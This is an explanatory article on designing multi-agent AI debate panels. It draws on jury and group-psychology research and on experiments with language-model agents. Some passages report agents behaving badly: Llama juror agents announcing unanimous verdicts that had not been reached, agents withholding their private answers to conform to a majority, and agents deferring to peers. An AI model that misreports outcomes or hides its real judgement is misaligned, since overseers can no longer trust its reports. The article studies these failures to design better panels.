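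Overall accuracy hardly changed, which is possible if agents seldom disagree. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, an agent is right and its peer wrong 50 times, and the reverse happens another 50 times. Suppose also that, with labels, the agent abandons 70% of its right answers in these disagreements and corrects 90% of its wrong ones, for a net gain of 10 right answers. If both rates then fall by the percentages above, the net gain rises to about 26. This large change in behavior adds only 16 right answers per 1,000 questions. Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, that removing labels adds no new evidence.

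Hiding labels sometimes made results worse. Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept its right answer when it saw labels but not when they were hidden. In four, the agent gave the two replies equal weight and chose the wrong one. In the fifth, it wrote at length and never gave a final answer.

The prompts differed in more than their labels. The standard prompt always put the peer's reply last, while the anonymized one shuffled the replies. Both then told the agent to consider "these agents' opinions", which in the standard prompt most naturally means those of the other agents. Some of the apparent deference may therefore have come from following that instruction. This might help explain why the results conflict with those of Batra and colleagues, whose three small models moved towards whichever reply was labelled as their own. A designer should test the exact wording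 of a prompt before assuming that labels will make agents either stubborn or deferential.

### Anonymous replies still show the majority

Hiding labels doesn't stop agents from counting votes. In the example above, one peer's reply gave the agent a 53% chance of switching because it counted four times as much as the agent's own. Four anonymous peers who all disagree would have the same effect if each reply counted equally, since the weights would again become 7 and 8. Choi and colleagues call this effect bandwagon bias and include it in their equations for larger groups. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B agents four disagreeing peers instead of one, the effect of the labels shrank on every benchmark. One possible explanation is that the number of opponents had become more important than who they were.

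Anonymity may do little to protect dissent. In Shu's code-review panels, judges saw replies without names and in random order, yet the panels became almost unanimous in one round. The judges could still see the verdicts, but that explains only part of the change, since most of it also occurred when judges had no peers.

To hide the tally as well, a program could remove the verdicts from replies and merge arguments that make the same point. If five agents claim that a function handles empty lists and one posts an empty list that makes it crash, each agent would read one claim and one counterexample. A careless merge could drop an important detail, so the program should keep the original replies available. It should also restore the count for the final decision, because agreement among agents with independent errors is evidence for their verdict.

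### Accountability and expertise

A secret vote can let a dissenter avoid giving reasons. In 2006, a single juror prevented a death sentence for the al-Qaeda operative Zacarias Moussaoui. According to the foreman, the holdout never explained the vote, and the other jurors couldn't work out who it was because the ballots were secret. Elster notes that the case could support an argument for public voting. If a correct minority behaved this way, it would block a wrong decision without persuading anyone, and nobody could tell it apart from a mistaken minority.

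Elster suggests a compromise in which jurors sign written ballots and the foreperson reads out the names and votes once everyone has voted. This prevents jurors from copying earlier votes while keeping them accountable for their own. If the jury votes again, though, jurors are already publicly committed to their first votes. Elster knows of no court that uses this method.

An AI panel can avoid this problem because its members and its supervisors don't need the same information. The program can require a reason with every vote and store both under the agent's name, while the other agents see only the reason. Supervisors can then trace a repeated mistake to a particular model. However, agents in a panel of different models may still recognize a model by its writing style.

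Expertise is harder to handle. On a question with two possible answers, suppose a specialist who is right 90% of the time disagrees with four generalists who are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the specialist is right in 64% of such disagreements:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4^4}{0.9 \times 0.4^4 + 0.1 \times 0.6^4} \approx 0.64$$

Without names or track records, the specialist looks like one ordinary agent outnumbered four to one.

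To test whether anonymity suppresses useful deference, Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles for the medical questions. Agents who disagreed with the "doctor" adopted its answer 52.2% of the time in the standard debate and 34.8% in the anonymized one. For a general "assistant", the rates were 64.3% and 42.9%. Both rates fell by a third, so anonymity didn't reduce deference to the doctor proportionally more than deference to the assistant.

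This test can't settle the question, because the doctor had no real advantage. Both roles scored about 80% when working alone. The other agents also may not have known which reply came from the doctor, because the standard prompt that Choi and colleagues published calls a peer's reply only an agent's opinion, without a title.

If one agent is more accurate than the others, the program can hide its identity during discussion and give its vote more weight in the final count. Other agents would have to judge its arguments on their merits, and the more accurate agent could still win the vote when outnumbered. The weight should be based on its measured accuracy on similar questions, not on a role in its prompt.

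## Making sure a minority's reasons are heard

Hiding names and tallies can reduce the pressure on a correct minority, but it doesn't get the minority's reasons into the discussion. If seven agents are split 5–2 and each writes 200 words a round, the transcript gains 1,000 words for the majority's answer and 400 for the minority's. A protocol can correct that imbalance, but whether this helps depends on why majorities win.

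### Social pressure or more arguments

One explanation is social pressure. Members give in because disagreeing is uncomfortable, or because they assume that most of the group can't be wrong. Another is that a larger faction raises more points, and the points persuade people. Suppose each juror who could make a certain point has a 30% chance of making it. If *n* jurors could make it, the chance that the jury hears it is

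$$1-(1-0.3)^n$$

On a jury split 10–2, a point that occurs to all ten members of the majority has a 97% chance of coming up, while one that occurs to both dissenters has a 51% chance. The jury would hear nearly all of the majority's case and about half of the minority's, even if nobody felt pressure to conform.

The 1984 mock-jury experiment by Garold Stasser and colleagues favors the second explanation, because opinions followed the number of arguments rather than the original split. Both explanations may apply to AI agents, since Shu's code reviewers moved closer to unanimity when they saw their peers' verdicts and slightly closer again when they also saw the reasons.

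### Minorities that never waver

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici began the research on minority influence, the effect that a smaller faction has on the opinions or thinking of the larger one. He argued that a minority can change minds by being consistent. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reviews the experiments that followed.

In the first, from 1969, groups of six named the colors of slides that were all blue and differed only in brightness. Two of the six were working for the researchers and called the slides green. When they did so every time, the other four said green in 8.42% of their answers, compared with 0.25% in a control group. When the two said green on only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was 1.25%, which did not differ reliably from the control group. In 1976, Moscovici and Elisabeth Lage repeated the test and added majorities:

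| Who called the blue slides green | Green answers from the other participants |
|---|---:|
| Nobody (control group) | 1.22% |
| Two of six, inconsistently | 0.75% |
| Two of six, every time | 10.07% |
| Four of six, inconsistently | 12.07% |
| Four of six, every time | 40.16% |

A consistent minority changed about a quarter as many of the participants' answers as a consistent majority did. Participants then judged colors by themselves as the shade changed gradually from blue to green. Only those who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group. Moscovici concluded that people go along with a majority in public, but that they examine a minority's claim and may come to accept it privately.

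Later tests cast doubt on one piece of evidence for this theory. After a blue slide disappears, people briefly see a yellow-orange afterimage, and after a green slide, a red-purple one. In 1980, Moscovici and Bernard Personnaz reported that people who had heard a supposed minority member call a blue slide green saw afterimages closer to red-purple. In one replication, majorities had the same effect, and in another, the shift appeared only among participants who suspected a trick. Martin later found that the original slide contained a lot of green light, and that a purely blue slide shifted the afterimage in the opposite direction. The original shift may have occurred simply because people looked harder at the slide after hearing a strange answer.

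A 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues supported half of the theory. As predicted, minorities had more effect on private and indirect measures than on public answers, but majorities also changed private opinions.

Another result is more relevant to AI panels, which often answer questions with one right answer. In 1984, Gabriel Mugny told some participants in a line-judging experiment that the task involved optical illusions, which gave them an obvious reason to think somebody was mistaken. The majority influenced both their public and private answers, while the minority lost all its influence. If an agent keeps repeating "this code is wrong", its objection could also look like a mistake unless it points to something the others can check.

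Dissenters also have better ways to appear consistent than repeating themselves. In a 1974 study, dissenters who varied their answers with the slide's brightness got others to say "green" more often than dissenters who said "green" every time. Mugny found that minorities using absolute language usually won less open agreement than those willing to soften some points. In a few studies, dogmatic minorities pushed people further away. A prompt that makes a dissenter less agreeable should therefore tell it to stand by its evidence but concede any point that others have answered.

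In the color experiments, the minority was also plainly wrong. Consistency can spread an error as well as a correct answer.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued in 1986 that dissent can improve a group's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. People who face a disagreeing majority feel stress and focus on the majority's answer. A disagreeing minority is less threatening, so people who face one consider more possibilities.

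Nemeth and Joel Wachtler had tested this in 1983 by asking groups of six which of six drawings contained a given figure. Three did, but only one was easy to spot. Either four or two members worked for the researchers and named the easy drawing plus one difficult one, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Participants copied these answers more often when a majority gave them. When a minority gave them, participants found more correct drawings that nobody had named, whether or not the minority was right.

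If this is correct, a group might benefit from appointing a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view whatever they believe. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment comparing this role with real dissent. Participants decided how much compensation to award, and learned that two others also favored a low amount. In some groups, a fourth person argued for a high amount, either apparently out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their existing view.

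In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded the solutions that groups produced. They compared real dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view matched the assigned role, one whose real view conflicted with it, and one whose view the group didn't know. Real dissent worked better than all three. Nemeth explains in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

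These results complicate the idea that only the number of arguments matters, since identical arguments had different effects. They also seem to conflict with Stasser's experiment, in which jurors successfully argued for a verdict they had not chosen. The other jurors may have taken those arguments as sincere.

The form of staged dissent may matter too. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocates with dialectical inquiry, a method that sets two plans against each other. Among the 25 groups, those with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

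Sincerity is hard to define for an AI agent. A workable substitute is to distinguish agents that disagreed with the majority before seeing the other agents' answers from those that disagree only because a prompt tells them to.

### When one member holds the deciding fact

A group can also fail because no one mentions the fact that would settle the question. In 1985, Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task that Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt later used. In this task, the facts everyone knows favor the wrong option, while facts that only individual members know favor the right one.

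Suppose three agents must choose a software library for a commercial product. All three know that library A is faster and better documented than library B. Only the third has read A's license, which forbids commercial use. The blind vote is 2–1 for A. The other two have little reason to change their votes if the third agent reports only its own, but quoting the license would show them that the product can't use A.

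In harder versions, no single member knows enough. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe an evacuation in which four agents choose among West City, East Town and North Hill. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and East Town through a tunnel, that both have shelter ready, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one further fact:

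- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. All four agents may choose wrongly in the blind round, in which case there is no correct minority to protect and giving dissenters extra time wouldn't help, so the protocol has to collect facts from every agent.

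People also find such tasks difficult. In three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to human groups, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 38.5% after discussion, but people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarized by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, found that groups discuss shared facts much more than facts known to one member. The earlier arithmetic shows how this could happen by chance. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a group of four has a 76% chance of hearing a fact everyone knows and a 30% chance of hearing one only a single member knows.

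A facilitator can help groups share slightly more information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups choosing among candidates disclosed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without help and 2.3 when a language model facilitated the whole group. When the facilitation was aimed at individual members, the average was 1.9, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no facilitation.

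### Hidden facts among AI agents

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which the relevant facts are divided among the members of a group. Groups averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best group, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1%. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents could usually solve with all the facts but not without them. The low scores therefore don't show how often agents miss private facts in ordinary work.

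The researchers then tried several remedies on 18 of the tasks, again with older models:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A separate agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them. If a program holds everything the agents have read, and it fits in a prompt, the simplest remedy is to give all of it to every agent. The third procedure is for when that isn't possible. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading answer may be wrong. Each then summarizes the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This also raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%.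 The experiment tested the steps together, so it doesn't show whether sharing facts or raising objections helped more.

Assigned dissenters were much less reliable. In a smaller test of four-agent groups, telling one agent to take an adversarial stance raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Designers who want a devil's advocate should therefore test it with the model they plan to use.

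### Why agents hold firm in one test and give way in another

In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had agents act out the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Each agent received a profile of one of the film's jurors, including the juror's biases and favorite arguments. All twelve ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout. Some juries began with assigned votes of 11–1 for guilt, some with the same votes plus an instruction to keep an open mind, and some with no assigned votes. Ersoz ran each combination of model and starting condition three times.

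Seventeen of the 18 juries hung, and the other, a Llama jury without assigned votes, acquitted. GPT-4o juries averaged one vote change or fewer in every condition. Llama juries averaged 2.0 with the standard prompt, 3.3 without assigned votes and 6.0 with the open-mind instruction. The software guaranteed the lone dissenter chances to speak, but that wasn't enough. Llama agents sometimes announced a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached, which is a good reason to let ordinary code count the votes.

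Ersoz suggests that heavier training on human feedback made GPT-4o rigid, but the juror profiles are a more likely cause. One juror, for example, is "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", so an agent that changed its vote would have to step out of character. Removing the assigned votes left the rest of each profile in place. Ersoz's hypothesis is based on two models, and in Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o changed about half its answers to disputed exam questions during full debate. An agent answering an exam question has no character to maintain, and may not see its earlier answer.

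A model's ability also affects when it changes its answer. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams, usually of three agents, puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie and spies who may do either. The agents first assigned a role to every character, then debated one character at a time. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Those in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in 3.6% when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the mixed teams. In some of these cases, the whole team may have been wrong, with no dissenter to listen to.

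Debate raised the share of six-character puzzles solved from 6% to 47%, but the baseline was the agents' first attempt at the whole puzzle. Agents working alone might also have improved by checking one character at a time. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed sound arguments were right over 90% of the time, and those that didn't were usually right less than 55% of the time. Part of this difference could arise because graders tend to rate correct arguments as sounder.

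Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a correct minority grows. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees withholds its view with probability *c*. If it withholds, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability *a*. If it speaks, it and others may reconsider. The net correction rate, *γ*, combines how often agents reconsider with how much more often they then choose the right answer than the wrong one. A small correct minority grows only if *c* is below

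$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the limit is about 55%. A small correct minority grows by 27% a round when agents withhold 30% of their dissent, and shrinks by 17% a round when they withhold 70%. In the model, deliberation can therefore fail either because agents keep their dissent to themselves or because they state it to others who won't reconsider.

Mansuri and colleagues measured these rates in nine models by comparing each agent's public answer with its answer to a separate private query. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Models that reason before answering withheld less, but their private answers moved towards the majority more readily, and they mainly shared facts that supported their own choice. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. When the researchers forced agents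 to state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini benefited. The other three models in that test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and private.

Encouraging agents to speak up is only a partial remedy. On one of the four benchmarks, agents that met disagreement switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right, so more open dissent wouldn't have helped them. The agents in these experiments exchanged only recommendations and single facts, so these rates might differ if agents could argue freely.

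### Giving dissenting reasons a place in the protocol

A program could give equal space to each position instead of to each agent. If seven agents split 5–2 and had 1,400 words in total, each side would get 700, and the five majority agents would have to combine their points. Stasser's experiment suggests that this rule would help a minority with good arguments, although it would help a minority with bad arguments just as much. None of the AI experiments above tests the rule by itself.

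Babu and colleagues tested a related system in which each agent reports how likely it considers each answer, and a program chooses the next speaker. The program picks the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average when the goal is to challenge or clarify the leading view, and the agent that has spoken least when the goal is to find new facts. Across 12 models, this system was more accurate on hidden-profile tasks than fixed turns or unstructured discussion. The system also tries out alternative moves before choosing one, so the choice of speaker may account for only part of the improvement.

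The protocol can also require the majority to answer each dissenting reason. The program would list every objection and delay the final vote until someone had replied to each with evidence. A unanimity rule may encourage majorities to do this, but a program can require it under any decision rule. In Shu's example, the other six judges would have had to address the bug itself. Li and colleagues' protocol requires every agent to give an objection to the leading answer, but it doesn't require anyone to answer the objections. Language models can always write a reply, so the dissenter should say whether it settles the point, and the log should keep any objection that remains open.

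A protocol could require any agent that changes its vote to name the fact or argument that persuaded it. If the explanation cites only the majority, the program would reject it and keep the earlier vote. This rule would have caught the switch by Shu's dissenter. The safeguard is untested, however, and an agent could learn to give a respectable reason for a change it made only to conform.

Automatic scores can miss this too. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether agents respond to one another and whether one agent dominates. These scores were associated with correct answers, especially when a group recovered from a wrong majority. But in multiple-choice debates, the responsiveness score rewards a well-justified move to a more popular answer, so an agent that conforms and explains itself fluently can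 score well. On test questions with known answers, a designer should also check how many of these justified changes go from right to wrong.

Finally, dissenters could meet before the whole panel does. In the death-penalty experiment by Kameda and Sugimori that Devine and colleagues describe, juries usually hung if their two dissenters had first met in a group of three. The dissenters outnumbered the third juror there, so they could develop their case and perhaps win an ally before facing the rest. An AI program can identify dissenters from the blind round and ask them to prepare a joint statement, but none of these AI experiments has tested this. A lone dissenter would have no partner, and assigning one would bring back the problems of a devil's advocate.

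Pairing dissenters protects a minority whether it is right or wrong. Two copies of one model may share a mistake and be less likely to drop it after talking to each other. The benefit therefore depends on how often minorities are right. In the earlier seven-agent examples, pairing would mostly protect errors when all questions were equally hard, but would be much more likely to help when half were easy and half hard.

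## Choosing the panel's members, its size and the decision rule

Dissenters can only support each other if the panel has at least two of them, which depends partly on its size. Suppose 20% of the available members would notice a particular flaw in an argument. If a designer picks *n* members at random, the chance that at least one would notice it is

$$1-0.8^n$$

and the chance that at least two would is

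$$1-0.8^n-n(0.2)(0.8)^{n-1}$$

| Panel size | At least one notices | At least two notice |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 6 | 74% | 34% |
| 12 | 93% | 73% |

Going from six members to twelve more than doubles the chance that a second person sees the flaw. A larger panel can also give a dissenter an ally even when the proportion of dissenters is the same, since a juror outvoted 5–1 is alone but one outvoted 10–2 is not.

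Twelve jury scholars made a similar argument to the US Supreme Court in *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2025). They calculate that a group making up 10% of the population would have a member on 72% of twelve-person juries but only 47% of six-person juries. They also cite a study in which a minority group made up 25.8% of the available jurors. The group was absent from 2% of the twelve-person juries and 28% of the six-person ones. Under random selection, it would have been absent from about 3% and 17%, so the six-person juries were even less representative than their size alone would predict.

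The brief asked the Court to overturn a 1970 decision that allows six-person criminal juries. In June 2026 the Court agreed to consider the question in another Florida case, as Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*.

Larger juries also seem to deliberate differently. The Cato Institute's *Kian v. Florida* argues for twelve-person juries on the grounds that they deliberate more thoroughly and remember the evidence more accurately. Michael Saks and Mollie Marti's 1997 meta-analysis found that larger juries deliberated longer and hung more often, but the evidence that they remembered more was less certain. In real civil trials, hung juries are rare at either size. Diamond and colleagues report that 0.8% of six-person federal juries and 2.7% of twelve-person Delaware juries hung, with unanimity required in both. The courts hear different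 cases, so jury size may not explain the difference.

### Why nine agents may be worth only two votes

Extra agents add little if they tend to make the same mistakes as the others. If *r* is the average correlation between two agents' errors, the number of independent votes that *n* agents are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average fluctuates by chance. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *n*. A correlation of *r* between votes multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which cancels some or all of the benefit of averaging.

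A designer can estimate *r* from blind-round answers to questions with known answers. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9%. If both are wrong on 18% instead, the correlation is (0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43. The designer repeats this for every pair and takes the average.

At a correlation of 0.44, nine agents are worth about two independent votes:

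| Average error correlation | 3 agents | 9 agents | 25 agents | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 25.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A panel is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent votes, however many agents it has, where *r* is the correlation between agents. At a correlation of 0.44, going from nine agents to 25 adds less than a fifth of an independent vote. Keeping nine agents but reducing the correlation to 0.2 would add about one and a half.

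A designer should check the majority's accuracy as well as *r*, because the number of effective votes doesn't show how accurate the panel will be. In the earlier example where half the questions were easy and half hard, the error correlation across the whole test is about 0.3, so seven agents count as about 2.5 effective votes, yet their majority vote was no more accurate than one agent.

Choosing panel members from different companies may reduce shared errors less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

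### Choosing members who know different things

Grim, Singer and colleagues used a computer model in *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions* to study which mix of jurors works best. Each simulated trial has 100 reasons, which point towards guilt or innocence and have strengths between 0 and 1. The correct verdict is the side with the greater total strength. Each of the twelve jurors starts with 15 reasons and favors the side with more strength among the reasons they know. At each step, a random juror shares a random reason with everyone.

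In the model, jurors belong to two groups. Half of the reasons for guilt are initially available only to group A, half of the reasons for innocence are available only to group B, and both groups can draw on the rest. Juries were most accurate when the two groups were the same size. When the evidence for innocence was especially strong, a jury with only three members from group B was about as accurate as the best juries in the basic model.

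In another version, the groups had access to different reasons that didn't systematically favor either side. Diversity still helped, because jurors brought fewer duplicate reasons. Limiting communication between the groups could also improve accuracy.

In the model, unanimous juries did better than those that stopped at a simple majority or at 80% agreement, whatever the mix of jurors. This is partly because the model's jurors remember every reason, never give in to pressure and change their minds only when the evidence changes. Waiting for unanimity therefore gives them time to hear more evidence. If agents instead agree because others do, waiting could spread a mistake.

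The benefits of different knowledge also depend on members sharing it, which the AI groups in the hidden-profile experiments often failed to do.

Diversity can also lower accuracy if the new members are much weaker than the existing ones. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and a designer adds two others that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is then right only 79% of the time. The weaker agents may still be useful for finding evidence, but they shouldn't have equal votes.

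One way to choose a new member is to count how many of the current panel's wrong answers on test questions the candidate gets right. The designer should weigh that count against any correct decisions the candidate's vote would reverse. But a candidate that is right on many of the questions the panel does worst on will usually start in the minority, so its value depends on how the panel treats dissent.

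### What changes when the majority needs every vote

In *Johnson v. Louisiana* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed states to convict defendants without a unanimous jury. The majority expected jurors to keep listening to dissenters whose votes they didn't need, while the dissenting justices feared that discussion would become "polite and academic conversation". In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court required unanimity to convict defendants of serious crimes. It based that decision on the historical meaning of a jury trial and rejected a cost-benefit argument, so the ruling doesn't settle which rule is more accurate.

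After the 1972 decision, researchers tested the justices' predictions with mock juries. In 1975, James Davis and colleagues compared unanimity with a two-thirds rule in juries of six and twelve. The choice of rule had little effect on verdicts, but unanimous juries took longer and held more polls. Charlan Nemeth compared unanimity with majority rule in 1977. Diamond and colleagues report that several experiments of this kind found that jurors were more satisfied and confident when they had to be unanimous.

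Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed 69 mock juries the same murder trial and randomly assigned each a rule requiring twelve, ten or eight of its twelve members to agree on a verdict. Juries that didn't need unanimity were more likely to vote in the first ten minutes and then vote often. Juries that needed unanimity usually voted later and discussed the evidence more thoroughly. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the rule itself changes how juries deliberate, but not that unanimous juries are more often right.

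A majority can ignore dissenters when it doesn't need their votes. On the recorded Arizona juries, six of the eight jurors could decide a case. Of the 50 juries, 33 were unanimous on every claim, one hung and 16 outvoted at least one holdout. On one of those 16, the foreperson told a dissenter, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." The jury then decided how to divide the fault and how much to award, with little further input from the dissenter.

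Another holdout understood a confusing legal instruction better than the majority did. The majority thought the owner of a dangerous site wasn't liable because the owner hadn't believed it was dangerous. The holdout correctly argued that the owner's belief didn't matter if the site really was dangerous. The jurors stopped discussing the instruction once a vote showed that the majority was large enough to reach a verdict. Under a unanimity rule, they might have asked the judge to explain the instruction.

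In a third case, one juror wanted to make a modest award to someone injured in a car accident. Two others showed some sympathy for the argument, but the jurors were already signing the verdict form. The judge would also have made an award.

Diamond and colleagues found no sign that the holdouts were unreasonable. The holdouts spoke about as much as other jurors and gave reasons based on the evidence. In 14 of the 16 cases, the researchers could compare the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have reached. The judge agreed with the majority in eight and sided with the holdouts, at least in part, in six. When juries were unanimous, judges agreed with them about 80% of the time. A judge can be wrong too, but the comparison suggests that outvoted dissent is a sign that a verdict is doubtful.

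Jurors also rated their deliberations more highly when the jury was unanimous. On a scale from 1 to 7, jurors on unanimous juries gave their colleagues an average of 6.0 for open-mindedness, compared with 5.1 from majority jurors and 4.4 from holdouts on divided juries. Majority jurors on divided juries also rated their deliberations as less thorough than jurors on unanimous juries did. These comparisons aren't experimental, and groups that agree may feel better about their discussions. However, Hastie and colleagues found the same pattern when they assigned decision rules at random.

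Some Arizona juries kept trying to reach unanimity after they had six votes, and others debated at length before outvoting dissenters.

### How unanimity could convict more innocent people

It seems obvious that requiring more votes to convict would protect innocent defendants. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that it could do the opposite if jurors think about when their votes matter. Here is a small example based on their model:

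1. A seven-person jury can convict only if all seven vote guilty. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror privately receives a clue that is right 70% of the time. Jurors want to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence.
2. A juror whose clue points to innocence considers how to vote. If anyone else votes not guilty, the defendant goes free anyway, so this juror's vote matters only when the other six vote guilty.
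3. If those six are following their clues, there are six clues for guilt and one for innocence. The chance of guilt is then 98.6%, so the juror should vote guilty despite the clue.
4. If everyone reasoned this way, all seven would always vote guilty and their votes would reveal nothing. The model settles at a point where jurors with innocent clues vote guilty about 70% of the time. Six guilty votes are then just strong enough evidence to cancel one innocent clue.

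The 70% in the last step is almost the same as the clues' accuracy, but only by coincidence. These are the results:

| Rule and behavior | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unanimity, jurors follow their clues | 0.02% | 8% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 19% | 52% |
| Four of seven votes, jurors follow their clues | 13% | 87% |

Under the four-vote rule, a juror's vote matters when the others are split 3–3. Those votes cancel out, so the juror has no reason to ignore the clue. A jury using simple majority rule therefore convicts fewer innocent people and more guilty ones than a jury voting strategically under unanimity.

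The result depends on the standard of proof. If strategic jurors convict only when they are at least 90% sure, they convict 0.5% of innocent defendants under unanimity and 3.2% under the four-vote rule, so unanimity is safer for innocent defendants on this small jury. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general result is that, as the jury grows, the risk of convicting an innocent person falls towards zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

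The model also leaves out discussion and hung juries. Jurors who could share their clues would have less need to guess from votes what others know. In the model, the defendant goes free if a juror blocks a conviction, but in a real trial this might lead to a retrial.

Laboratory experiments partly support the argument. In 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey gave private clues to people in groups of three and six. When the rule was unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of guilt even though their own clue pointed to innocence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

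The marble experiment by Anderson and colleagues also suggests strategic voting. When twelve students voted simultaneously and a red verdict required unanimity, their groups were right 65% of the time. If every student had voted for the color they drew, the groups would have been right only about half the time, because all twelve would draw red marbles from the red cup only about 3% of the time. Many students with blue marbles must have voted red.

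Telling the agents on an AI panel about the decision rule could change their votes. Designers can ask each agent for its own judgement without disclosing how many votes a decision requires, which is safer than assuming that agents won't vote strategically.

### Votes that tip the decision

Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, studied another way a threshold can affect votes. They examined 1,960 criminal juries in Louisiana from 2011 to 2016, when ten of twelve votes were enough for a verdict. Seventeen percent of the juries ended with exactly ten votes to convict, but fewer than 1% ended with nine. Davenport and Winet suggest that jurors who could turn a hung jury into a conviction were especially likely to vote guilty.

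The gap could also arise simply because a jury has to keep talking until it has ten votes and can then stop. Many juries would therefore finish at ten even if jurors felt no special pressure to cast the deciding vote. Davenport and Winet acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations with the Louisiana data, and they ran experiments to isolate the effect.

In one experiment, participants voted on whether to punish someone who had kept $0.80 of a dollar and shared $0.20. They learned that three other group members had voted 2–1 to punish. Some participants were told that the group needed three votes to reach a decision, so theirs could be decisive. Others were told that it needed four, so the group could not reach a decision however they voted. Sixty percent voted to punish when their vote could be decisive, compared with 40% when it couldn't.

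A larger experiment used groups of twelve and thresholds of ten, eleven or twelve votes. Again, 60% voted to punish when they could tip the decision, compared with 47% when their group was two votes short. Those who could tip it also said the target deserved more punishment, but only if the researchers asked after showing them the other votes. Being close to a decision seems to have changed their stated opinions as well as their votes.

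The effect did not appear when the group was one vote short of an acquittal. About 74% voted to acquit whether or not their vote could decide the outcome. However, a separate experiment with trivia questions found a similar effect for either answer. An AI panel choosing between factual answers may be more like the trivia groups than like people deciding on punishment.

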